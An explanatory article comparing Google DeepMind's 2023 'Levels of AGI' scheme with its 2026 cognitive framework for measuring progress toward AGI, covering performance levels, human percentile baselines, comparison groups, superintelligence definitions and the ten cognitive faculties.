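# How DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework for AGI relates to its earlier Levels of AGI

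## The two papers and what each one says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree about how to define it more precisely, and so about how close today's systems are to it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, has published two schemes for describing the distance. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a classification, the Levels scheme, which ranks systems by how well they do tasks compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they can handle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan for measurement, the cognitive framework, which divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities, called cognitive faculties, and proposes comparing AI systems with people on each.

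Both frameworks use benchmarks, percentiles and human baselines. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can give different systems the same test. A raw score means little by itself, so testers often convert it to a percentile. A system at the 90th percentile outscores 90% of a comparison group. To calculate the percentile, testers need a human baseline, which is the scores of a sample of people on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on who is in the sample. A system translating from Finnish might outscore nearly all randomly chosen adults, since most adults know no Finnish, and still rank in the bottom half among professional translators.

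Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks or abilities it can handle at a given level of performance. A chess program, for example, has very high performance but almost no generality.

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 article about military technologies, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence almost anywhere. In 2001 Shane Legg, an author of both DeepMind papers, independently came up with the term and suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it as a book title. Legg and Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition leaves vague which tasks and which people it means. The two papers differ largely in how far they go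 in answering those two questions.

### The Levels paper, 2023 and 2024

Meredith Ringel Morris and seven co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, published the Levels paper in November 2023 and updated it in January 2024. The conference version appeared in July 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), as *Position* (2024) by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. "Position" is ICML's label for papers that argue for a view, and it fits this paper, which reports no experiments. Both abstracts describe levels of performance, generality and autonomy, and both use the phrase "common language". Only the earlier abstract expresses the hope that the scheme will be useful in the way that the levels of autonomous driving are.

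"Levels of AGI" is mainly meant to give researchers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and describing where the field stands, and to give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. Morris and colleagues sort AI systems into a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, from "Emerging" up to "Superhuman", and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones. They place the ChatGPT of 2023 under "Emerging AGI" and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top of the narrow column. They call these placements approximations and say that an unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark. A separate scale of six autonomy levels, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", describes how people and an AI system divide the work.

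Before building the grid they went through nine existing definitions of AGI and neighbouring ideas. Their reason was that the concept carries a lot of weight for something so loosely defined. Laboratories name it as their goal, forecasters make predictions about it, and some people use it to mark the point where extreme risks begin. Yet 100 experts asked for a definition would, they write, probably give 100 related but different ones. The nine they chose run from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a person tries to tell from text alone whether a machine or a human is writing, to a 2023 argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the best language models already were AGIs. They were not trying to pick a winner. They noted what each definition got right and wrong, and drew out six principles that any definition of AGI should meet:

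1. Focus on capabilities, not processes. What matters is what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. An AGI need not think in a human-like way or be conscious. One of the nine definitions, John Searle's "strong AI", says that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and the authors found it impractical because scientists have no agreed method of checking for consciousness.
2. Focus on generality and performance together. This is their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who treated generality as the key property. A model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough.
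3. Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical tasks add to a system's generality, but an AGI does not need a robot body. It does need metacognitive abilities, which for these authors include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for help.
4. Focus on potential, not deployment. Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, ties AGI to the economy: its test is whether highly autonomous systems do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The authors object that a system might be capable of such work and still produce no economic value, for legal, ethical or social reasons.
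5. Focus on ecological validity. Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, and "value" here covers social and artistic value as well as money. Testers may have to give up some traditional measures that are easy to automate.
6. Focus on the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. With several levels, rival definitions can coexist as different points on one route. The authors place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", Legg's at "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's at "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher.

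"Cognitive, not physical" is a fair summary of what the third principle in "Levels of AGI" says about robots, but it leaves out metacognition, which the paper treats as a prerequisite for generality.

The grid is based on two of the principles, the one about generality and performance and the one about the path. The other four concern measurement, but Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They explained that developing one was immensely complex and that other organisations and disciplines should have a say in it. Instead, they described the properties a good benchmark would have and left building it for later. Of the two questions about the Legg and Goertzel definition, they answered "which people?" (for most of the levels, adults who have the skill in question) but only sketched an answer to "what tasks?"

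### The cognitive framework, March 2026

Ryan Burnell and twelve co-authors dated their paper 16 March 2026. Google announced it the next day in a blog post by Burnell and Kelly, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), and the paper went up on the preprint server arXiv in May, still with its March date. The blog post has almost the same title as the paper, but Burnell and Kelly give the paper's subtitle as "A Cognitive Taxonomy", while the title page has "A Cognitive Framework". They also call the paper's ten faculties "abilities".

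Both papers list Morris, Allan Dafoe and Legg as authors. Morris led the first and is eighth of thirteen authors on the second, which Burnell led. Legg is last on both. The other ten authors on the 2026 paper are new to the project, and its acknowledgements list nearly forty more contributors from across Google. Between the two papers, Burnell and Morris also worked together on a January 2026 DeepMind technical report about the unevenness of AI abilities. The second paper therefore comes from a mostly new team with ties to the first, not from an outside group competing with it.

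Burnell and colleagues write that because nobody has settled how to measure general intelligence, people often underestimate or overhype today's AI tools, researchers struggle to communicate progress, and policymakers struggle to write effective rules. They propose a taxonomy and a three-stage protocol to address this. The taxonomy organises the abilities that research on human cognition, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, suggests are important for intelligent behaviour. In the protocol, evaluators give an AI system a broad set of cognitive tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then chart where the system stands among those people in each of the taxonomy's ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues call this chart a cognitive profile.

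The main text of the 2026 paper takes nine pages, and the detailed taxonomy in the appendix takes twelve, with entries as specific as judging the direction of a sound or remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop. The paper reports no results, and its only profiles are of three hypothetical systems. "Levels of AGI" goes further in this one respect, classifying ChatGPT and AlphaFold based on published descriptions and the authors' own experience. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests are inadequate because they leave large gaps in coverage and many good benchmarks are fully public, so a system may have seen the questions in training.

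They also call the list a starting point and say they did not set out to write the definitive account of cognition. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines. In the blog post, Burnell and Kelly describe cognitive science as "one important piece of the puzzle" and expect tracking progress to take many methods.

The two papers describe the goal differently. Morris and colleagues open by describing AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at *most* tasks. Burnell and colleagues give no one-line definition of their own, but the milestone they describe is a system with *all* the cognitive capabilities that humans have. That is a stricter standard, because a system that is excellent in most areas but poor in one could meet the first description and not the second.

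### What the 2026 authors say about the Levels scheme

In the 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues discuss the Levels of AGI only briefly, in one paragraph of the introduction and the opening of the next. After a short history of the term AGI, they write that the field needs precise and robust ways to measure progress. They describe the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, as "a first step in this direction" that "proposed a series of important stages on the path toward general intelligence". They cite the ICML version.

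The 2026 paper then says that Levels of AGI treats intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct" and holds that a system should be both highly capable and highly general. "Multidimensional" suits a grid with two axes. "Continuous" is a looser fit for a scheme best known for its numbered steps, though most of the steps are based on percentiles. The description suits the newer work very well, because a cognitive profile has ten dimensions and places a system on each one along the spread of human scores, with no named steps. The 2026 paper also keeps the pairing of capability and generality. It hypothesizes that the ten faculties together capture what a system needs "to be both highly general and highly capable".

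In the 2026 paper, the DeepMind researchers add that human capabilities are a key reference point on both dimensions, but "what remains less clear" is how to tell how far AI systems are from matching those capabilities. They criticize the benchmarks that other researchers have proposed in the past few years, not the Levels scheme. In their view, these benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

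One sentence in the abstract sounds harsher. It says that despite all the discussion of AGI "there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward it". This is odd, because less than three years before, three of the people who wrote it had published a framework for "operationalizing progress" toward AGI, which means making that progress measurable. The emphasis is probably on *measuring*. The Levels scheme names the stages but has no test for telling which stage a system has reached, as "Levels of AGI" acknowledges.

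Burnell and colleagues do not say that the cognitive framework replaces the Levels scheme. They also do not say how to convert one into the other, and they give no rule for deciding which profiles would count as "Competent AGI" or "Expert AGI".

### A common confusion

The five performance levels and the autonomy levels come from the 2023 Levels paper, though some press coverage has wrongly presented them as part of the March 2026 paper. Burnell and colleagues name the earlier scheme in the passage just described but list neither set of levels. Burnell and Kelly do not mention levels of any kind in the announcement.

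The two papers are easy to confuse. Both come from the same laboratory, have "progress" and "AGI" in their titles and share three authors, and the 2026 paper cites the 2023 one. Both also use percentiles. The 50th and 99th mark named levels in the 2023 grid and reappear in the 2026 paper's examples of possible cognitive profiles. A reader who merged the two would wrongly think that the 2026 paper grades AI systems afresh or proposes a new view of how much autonomy to give them.

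Both papers focus on capabilities. This focus is the first of the six principles in "Levels of AGI", and Burnell and colleagues restate it in the 2026 paper, where the taxonomy focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so". Coverage that credits the 2026 paper with this idea is correct, but the earlier paper had already stated it.

| Element | Levels scheme (2023, revised 2024) | Cognitive framework (2026) |
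|---|---|---|
| Review of nine definitions and list of six principles | Yes | No |
| Five named performance levels | Yes | No |
| Six autonomy levels | Yes | No |
| Focus on capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with people by percentile | Yes | Yes |
| Real AI systems placed on the scale | Yes, as approximations | No, hypothetical systems only |
| Ten cognitive faculties | No | Yes |
| Three-stage test protocol | No | Yes |
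| Cognitive profiles | No | Yes |

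## Performance: named levels and human percentiles

Morris and colleagues turn percentiles into named levels. Their scale runs from Level 0, for software that is not AI, to Level 5, and they give examples of narrow and general systems at each level they think existing systems have reached.

### The 2023 scale

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
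| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, Jigsaw's toxicity detectors, PaLI; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
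| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; the authors call such a system artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Among the examples, Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where software hands small jobs to paid workers, so its generality comes from people. SHRDLU, written around 1970, followed typed English commands about a world of toy blocks. PaLI answers questions about pictures, while Imagen and DALL-E 2 produce pictures from descriptions. Deep Blue and Stockfish play chess, AlphaGo plays Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself.

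Each threshold is a minimum that a narrow system has to reach on its own task and a general system has to reach on most of a wide range of tasks. The steps between levels are uneven. Half of skilled people can match or beat a system that has just reached Competent, but only one in ten can at Expert, one in a hundred at Virtuoso, and none at Superhuman.

The comparison group changes between Level 1 (Emerging) and Level 2 (Competent). An Emerging system only has to match an unskilled person. From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Emerging is therefore a very wide band, from the level of an unskilled person to just below that of the median skilled adult.

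Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule requires a comparison with people who can draw, and being better than 90% of them is much harder. They withhold the Virtuoso rating because DALL-E 2 draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces garbled text.

"Levels of AGI" also says that a system that is Expert in theory may be only Competent in practice. Most users of DALL-E 2 could not write the prompts that got the best results, and skilled prompt writers were selling theirs online. The rating therefore describes what the system can do when a skilled user writes the prompts.

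Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at Level 4, although they beat Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol, two of the strongest players in the history of their games. Each program lost a game in its match, which may be why neither is at Level 5.

### Percentiles without names

Burnell and colleagues keep the percentiles but drop the named levels, so a cognitive profile can show progress within what was a single level on the 2023 scale. For example, a profile would show a system's improvement from the 55th percentile to the 85th, whereas on the 2023 scale the system would have stayed Competent, assuming the same comparison group.

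The 2026 paper explains roughly what scoring at the median or the 99th percentile means. A system below the median in one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. One above the median in all ten faculties will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. These examples don't include the 90th percentile, which marks Expert in the older scheme.

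Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, which suits a continuous scale. If a system's estimated standing is the 52nd percentile, give or take five points, a chart can show that range, whereas testers using named levels have to place the system either above or below the Competent threshold.

Dropping the names also has a drawback. A regulator can write "Expert AGI" into a rule, and a journalist can put it in a headline. A chart of ten percentiles gives more information, but someone still has to decide which percentile is high enough to matter.

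### Skilled adults or all adults

The change in comparison group affects the numbers more than the change in names, though the names are more visible. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which they equate with a US high-school degree. The sample would be broad in order to capture the full range of human ability. It would exclude children and less educated adults because the framework is also meant to show how systems will cope with real situations, which draw on knowledge that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education.

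Suppose, ignoring the education requirement, that 10% of adults can program, and that an AI system programs better than every non-programmer and 20% of programmers. Out of 1,000 adults, it beats 920: all 900 who cannot program and 20 of the 100 who can. The system is therefore at the 92nd percentile of all adults but the 20th percentile of skilled ones. Because the 2023 scale compares systems with skilled adults, it would rate this system below Competent, even though a score of 92 on that scale would be Expert.

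The same calculation works for any skill. Let s be the share of adults who have the skill and p the share of those skilled adults whom the system beats. If the system also beats everyone without the skill, it beats a share of (1 − s) + s × p of all adults. With s at 10%, the thresholds are as follows.

| Share of programmers beaten | Level on the 2023 scale, for programming | Percentile among all adults |
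|---|---|---|
| 20% | Emerging | 92 |
| 50% | Competent | 95 |
| 90% | Expert | 99 |
| 99% | Virtuoso | 99.9 |
| 100% | Superhuman | 100 |

The levels from Competent to Superhuman all fall within the top five percentile points. The range is even narrower for rarer skills. If only 1% of adults have a skill, a system that outperforms the other 99% reaches the 99th percentile without outperforming anyone who has it. If everyone has the skill, s is 1 and the two percentiles are the same.

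A 2026 percentile therefore can't be converted directly into a 2023 level, because the conversion depends on how common each skill is. The education requirement also shifts the figures, since people who finished secondary school will do better on many tests than adults in general. And the percentiles in a cognitive profile are for whole faculties, each of which covers many tasks.

The size of the gap will differ between faculties. Nearly every adult can pay attention to something and ignore distractions, so for attention it matters little whether the comparison is with skilled adults or adults in general. Memory is mixed, because in the 2026 taxonomy it includes remembering events, which everyone does, and specialist knowledge of law, medicine and finance, which few people have. Generation, the faculty of producing outputs, likewise includes both speaking and writing code.

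Skilled adults are the right comparison group for deciding whether to use a system for a job. A hospital considering a program to read X-rays wants to know how it compares with radiologists. Knowing that the program beats 99% of the public doesn't help, since most people cannot read X-rays.

Someone has to decide, task by task, who counts as skilled, and that choice can change a system's level. Suppose that in the programming example the testers also count as programmers another 10% of adults, who once took a short course, and that the system beats all of them. There are now 200 programmers in every 1,000 adults and the system beats 120, so it rises from the 20th percentile of programmers to the 60th, and from Emerging to Competent, without having improved. Its percentile among all adults is still 92.

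A representative sample avoids that decision. The same people take every test, so a system's percentiles for memory and reasoning can be shown on the same chart. This also suits Burnell and colleagues' aim of comparing machines with people in general. But the sample is weak at the high end. In the example, only 100 of 1,000 representative adults would be programmers, so a single person would determine the 99th percentile of programmers. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that no practical sample is likely to capture everything humans can do, and that a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

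*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets yet another standard, requiring an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. A score of 90% means that a system has covered 90% of the distance to this fixed standard, not that it outperforms 90% of people. Burnell and colleagues criticize this benchmark, among others.

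People also tend to drop the word "skilled" when they describe the 2023 scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) defines Competent as better than 50% of people and Expert as better than 90%. It also lists AlphaGo as Superhuman, whereas the 2023 scale lists it as Virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports both details correctly.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, makes the same slip. It uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI. But a Competent system has to match the median person who has the relevant skill, which is a much higher standard for skills most people lack, such as programming or reading X-rays. The paper probably uses the phrase as shorthand and doesn't mean to lower the standard, since it offers its definitions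 as informal and shares two authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, with *Levels of AGI*.

### A new name for Level 4

Morris and colleagues revised their preprint again in September 2025. They kept every threshold but renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", explaining in a footnote that the new word "better captures this capability level". The paper's conclusion still lists Virtuoso.

The 2025 version of "Levels of AGI" does not re-rate any systems either. Its assessment of language models is still dated September 2023, and its table still lists ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as the examples of Emerging AGI, with no systems at higher levels in the general column. It is therefore not evidence that no system had reached Competent AGI by 2025.

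The new name came from DeepMind's safety researchers. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how the company might prevent AGI from causing harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. They planned for "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)", a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their plan covers chatbots, agents that act on their own, systems that learn new concepts and some aspects of recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for future work.

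They stop at Level 4 even though they see no fundamental obstacle to AI progress at the human level and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They do so because they assume that if developers add computing power and research effort gradually, capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps. Safety researchers can then prepare for the next few stages, test their methods as they go and put off later ones.

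For this purpose, a named level with a fixed threshold is more convenient than a profile, because a plan needs a boundary. The comparison group also matters, because if Shah and colleagues had written "the 99th percentile of adults", their plan would have covered much weaker systems. In the programming example, that percentile corresponds to outperforming 90% of programmers, which is only the Expert level.

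Level 4 is the scope of the safety plan, not DeepMind's definition of AGI. The accompanying blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) by Dragan, Shah and colleagues, describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and suggests that it could arrive within the coming years. That definition is much closer to Competent. Combining the post's forecast with the paper's level would greatly overstate the capability DeepMind was predicting.

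A 2024 paper by other researchers, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, keeps the thresholds but adds a category to the grid between narrow and general. This category is for "specialized generalists", systems with broad abilities that also excel in a particular field. The paper's examples of the first stage are MedPrompt and Med-Gemini, which apply general language models to medicine.

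### The top of the scale

At Level 5, it stops mattering whether a system is compared with skilled adults or all adults, since a system that beats every skilled person at a task will normally beat everyone else too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites the Levels paper for the idea of superintelligence and describes it as outdoing 100% of skilled humans, which sets the same bar as Morris and colleagues' "100% of humans".

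*Levels of AGI* puts AlphaFold at Level 5 because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists. A general system at Level 5, which the paper calls artificial superintelligence, would do a wide range of tasks better than any human can. It might also outperform everyone by doing things that people cannot do at all. The paper's examples are reading thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge amounts of data and communicating with animals.

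The 2026 protocol cannot score an ability that people lack, because without human scores there is no percentile. Burnell and colleagues mention two such abilities that AI systems already have: perceiving the world through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. They leave such abilities to later versions of the taxonomy.

Even for ordinary human tasks, testing a sample of people cannot show that a system beats everyone. If a system outscores all 1,000 people in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the population would do better, which is 150,000 people in a country of 50 million adults. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match or beat the best score in the sample, and they note in a footnote that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They are not quite consistent about the strongest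 of their three hypothetical systems, which they place at the 99th percentile in the text but above the sample maximum in the chart's caption.

Percentiles also stop at 100, so they don't measure differences among systems that outperform every human. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that never loses to anyone are both rated Superhuman.

That is a serious limitation for researchers who study what comes after AGI, and Genewein and colleagues set a different bar for superintelligence. They describe their ASI as similar to the final level of the 2023 scale, except that it has to outperform large groups of experts instead of individual ones, on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. They use groups because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, as today's language models do. That makes it hard to say whether it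 should be compared with a person or an organisation, so they set the bar high enough for both.

In the more concrete version of this comparison, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should finish the same work at least ten times faster. Such a group is comparable to a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010.

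The comparison fixes human technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools. If any tool were allowed, experts could in principle meet every challenge by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. "Levels of AGI" faced a milder form of this problem and left open whether the people in a comparison should have AI tools. It suggested that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

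Genewein and colleagues also consider defining ASI as the point where adding a large group of humans to the system would no longer improve its results. They decide against this "human obsolescence" definition because it might set a much higher bar, as people could keep using AI to amplify their own abilities for a long time. They also think it invites misunderstanding, since even a system that gained nothing from human thinking would need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

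A system that beat every individual human at everything but could not match a large company would count as superintelligence under the 2023 definition but not under the 2026 one. Genewein and colleagues concede that even a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI. They draw no finer distinctions in that range, so they have no separate terms for the 2023 levels Expert and Virtuoso, or for a system that only just reaches Superhuman.

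The new bar is also harder to measure. Testing a system against it directly would be impractical, because it would require assembling 20,000 experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010 and waiting ten years for the result. This matters less because the bar is meant for discussing how AI might develop beyond the human level, not for grading systems.

For a scale that continues past the best humans, they use a theoretical measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Because the score requires no human sample, the scale extends beyond human performance, up to AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that achieves the highest possible score but that no real computer could run. On this view, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI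 and ASI are two regions of it whose exact borders matter little as long as the regions are far apart. Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026) also begins with the continuum of general intelligence before discussing possible routes from AGI to ASI.

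## Generality: from an open list of tasks to ten faculties

The Levels scheme separates narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. Many systems fit neither description well. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a program that drafts, translates and summarises legal documents does a clearly scoped set of tasks or a wide range of them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system has to master, and whether some are compulsory.

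Levels of AGI calls for a benchmark that covers language, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning new skills and creativity, among other things. Since nobody can list every task that a sufficiently general system could do, it proposes a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. It suggests that the proportion of tasks a system must pass will be very high but short of 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent. The paper is less consistent about whether any tasks should be compulsory. Its third principle makes metacognitive abilities a prerequisite for generality, but it later leaves open whether a general system must always be able to do metacognitive tasks.

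Burnell and colleagues list abilities instead of tasks. The possible tasks are endless, but a limited number of abilities may underlie them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three metres without watching the attempt. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past jumps is much less useful unless we also know how high the bars were. Such predictions are valuable for a general system because it will face many tasks that no tester thought of. They work only if the listed abilities determine how well a system copes with new tasks, which Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show.

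The 2026 paper gives no required proportion, but it does treat every faculty as important.

### The ten faculties

Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic ones. Burnell and colleagues describe few concrete tasks, so the last column gives examples.

| Faculty | What it is | Some of its sub-abilities | Example of a task |
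|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Judging depth, recognising objects, understanding speech | Pick out one voice in a recording of a crowded room |
| Generation | Producing outputs such as text, speech and actions | Choosing words, writing code, controlling a computer | Read a sentence aloud so that it sounds sad |
| Attention | Focusing limited cognitive resources | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes | Watch an hour of security footage and report when a door opens |
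| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge, skills or behaviours | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, learning by watching | Pick up an unfamiliar card game by watching others play |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | World knowledge, memory for events, remembering to do something later | Recall the order in which three visitors arrived yesterday |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy | Conclude from "no members pay" and "Ana pays" that Ana is not a member |
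| Metacognition | Knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, noticing errors | Give a probability of being right for each answer in a quiz |
| Executive functions | Regulating thoughts and actions to reach a goal | Planning, suppressing habits, switching between ways of thinking | Sort cards by colour, then by shape when the rule changes without warning |
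| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems | Solving unfamiliar puzzles, spatial problems, scientific discovery | Find out why a lamp does not light |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Reading facial expressions, theory of mind, negotiation | Predict where someone will look for keys that a friend has moved |

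Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. In the last example, the person will look where the keys used to be, and a system can predict this only if it keeps track of what the person doesn't know.

Generation covers carrying out an action but not choosing it. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with a clever but clumsy tennis player, who picks the right shot and then misses it. Learning is acquiring knowledge, and memory is keeping it. A system that can recall old facts but cannot update them has failed at learning, while one that learns something and later loses it has failed at memory. Calculation comes under reasoning, but applying mathematical techniques to a problem comes under problem solving, which also includes understanding the problem, breaking it into sub-goals and planning the steps.

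Language has no faculty of its own in the 2026 framework, although linguistic ability comes first on the 2023 paper's suggested list. The framework puts understanding language under perception, grammar and word choice under generation, and picking up a new language under learning. A system needs to master only one language to demonstrate reading comprehension, and the number of languages it knows counts as memory.

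### What moved after 2023

In the Levels paper, Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to test metacognitive abilities, including learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and social abilities such as theory of mind. Burnell and colleagues use "metacognition" more narrowly, to mean a system's knowledge and control of its own cognitive processes. They make learning a separate faculty and put theory of mind under social cognition, where some researchers already placed it, as Morris and colleagues had noted. Two smaller items remain under metacognition: choosing a good strategy for learning, and calibration, which means judging correctly how likely one is to be right.

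Most of this change is relabelling, because evaluators still have to test the same abilities. But metacognition, which was singled out in the 2023 grid's definition of a general system, is only one of ten faculties in the 2026 framework.

The 2026 taxonomy has no separate entry for knowing when to ask for help, though it includes several components of that ability, such as knowledge of one's limitations, calibration, and using this self-knowledge to change strategy. Its examples of changing strategy are correcting errors and choosing how to study, and they don't include turning to someone else. A system could therefore score well for calibration by accurately reporting that it is 40% sure of an answer, then go ahead without asking anyone. Asking for help may have been omitted because it depends partly on inclination. Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do as separate from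 what it can do, and leave such tendencies out of the taxonomy.

Testers could at least check whether a system takes its uncertainty into account when it acts. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon suggests letting a model bet on its answers or abstain. The blogger and a partner won the executive-functions prize in a test-design contest run by DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, abstaining earns nothing, and the system is trying to maximise its average score. A system with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering, so it should answer only when p is above 75%. If it keeps answering questions that it gets right half the time, either it is overconfident or it isn't using its estimate of its own accuracy.

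Creativity was on the 2023 wish list but is not a faculty in 2026, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it and measure it objectively. Creative work is commonly defined as both novel and of high quality, but they argue that judgments of quality are subjective and differ between fields, especially when the work has entirely new features. They add that novelty and quality are arguably characteristic of intelligent behaviour in general.

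The 2026 cognitive framework suggests testing the processes that contribute to creativity, such as world knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility. In its discussion of creativity, flexibility includes coming up with many distinct ideas, but the appendix defines flexibility only as switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. A tester who worked from the appendix alone would therefore leave out the part of flexibility closest to creativity. The appendix does list generating novel hypotheses and solutions, but only for scientific questions.

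Speed isn't a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it across all the faculties.

The role of physical ability is harder to interpret. The 2023 paper did not require it of an AGI, but the 2026 framework lists motor control, the ability to control a body or a robot's moving parts, under generation, alongside computer control and tool use. This doesn't mean that an AGI must now have a body. Burnell and colleagues state no such rule, and because a profile gives one score for generation as a whole, a system without a body could still do well through text, speech and computer control.

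Still, they say a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit" the sub-abilities. A footnote says that a system may not need every sense, but they make no similar exception for outputs. How much having no body would lower a system's score depends on how testers combine the scores, which they don't specify. If testers weighted text, audio and actions equally, and divided the weight for actions equally among motor control, computer control and tool use, motor control would make up a ninth of the generation score.

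The framework also treats the body unevenly. It mentions touch, smell and temperature perception only briefly, as senses that might be useful for cooking or manufacturing. A robot that moved its hands well but couldn't feel what it was holding would not score lower on perception.

Other taxonomies are clearer about which physical or sensory abilities they exclude. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, exclude fine motor control because they see no meaningful equivalent of it in language models. *A Definition of AGI* also leaves out six physical or sensory domains of the human model it builds on, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains.

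### Abilities that people lack

People have no separate sense for text and read with their eyes or, in braille, their fingers. A language model receives text more directly, after software has split it into chunks called tokens and converted these into numbers. This process loses some information, which helps explain why models have failed at questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

Text perception is a sense that people don't have, but Burnell and colleagues include it because text is central to modern society and to how AI systems learn about the world. They think of it as an easier version of reading, and say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Testers can therefore compare an AI system's text perception with human reading.

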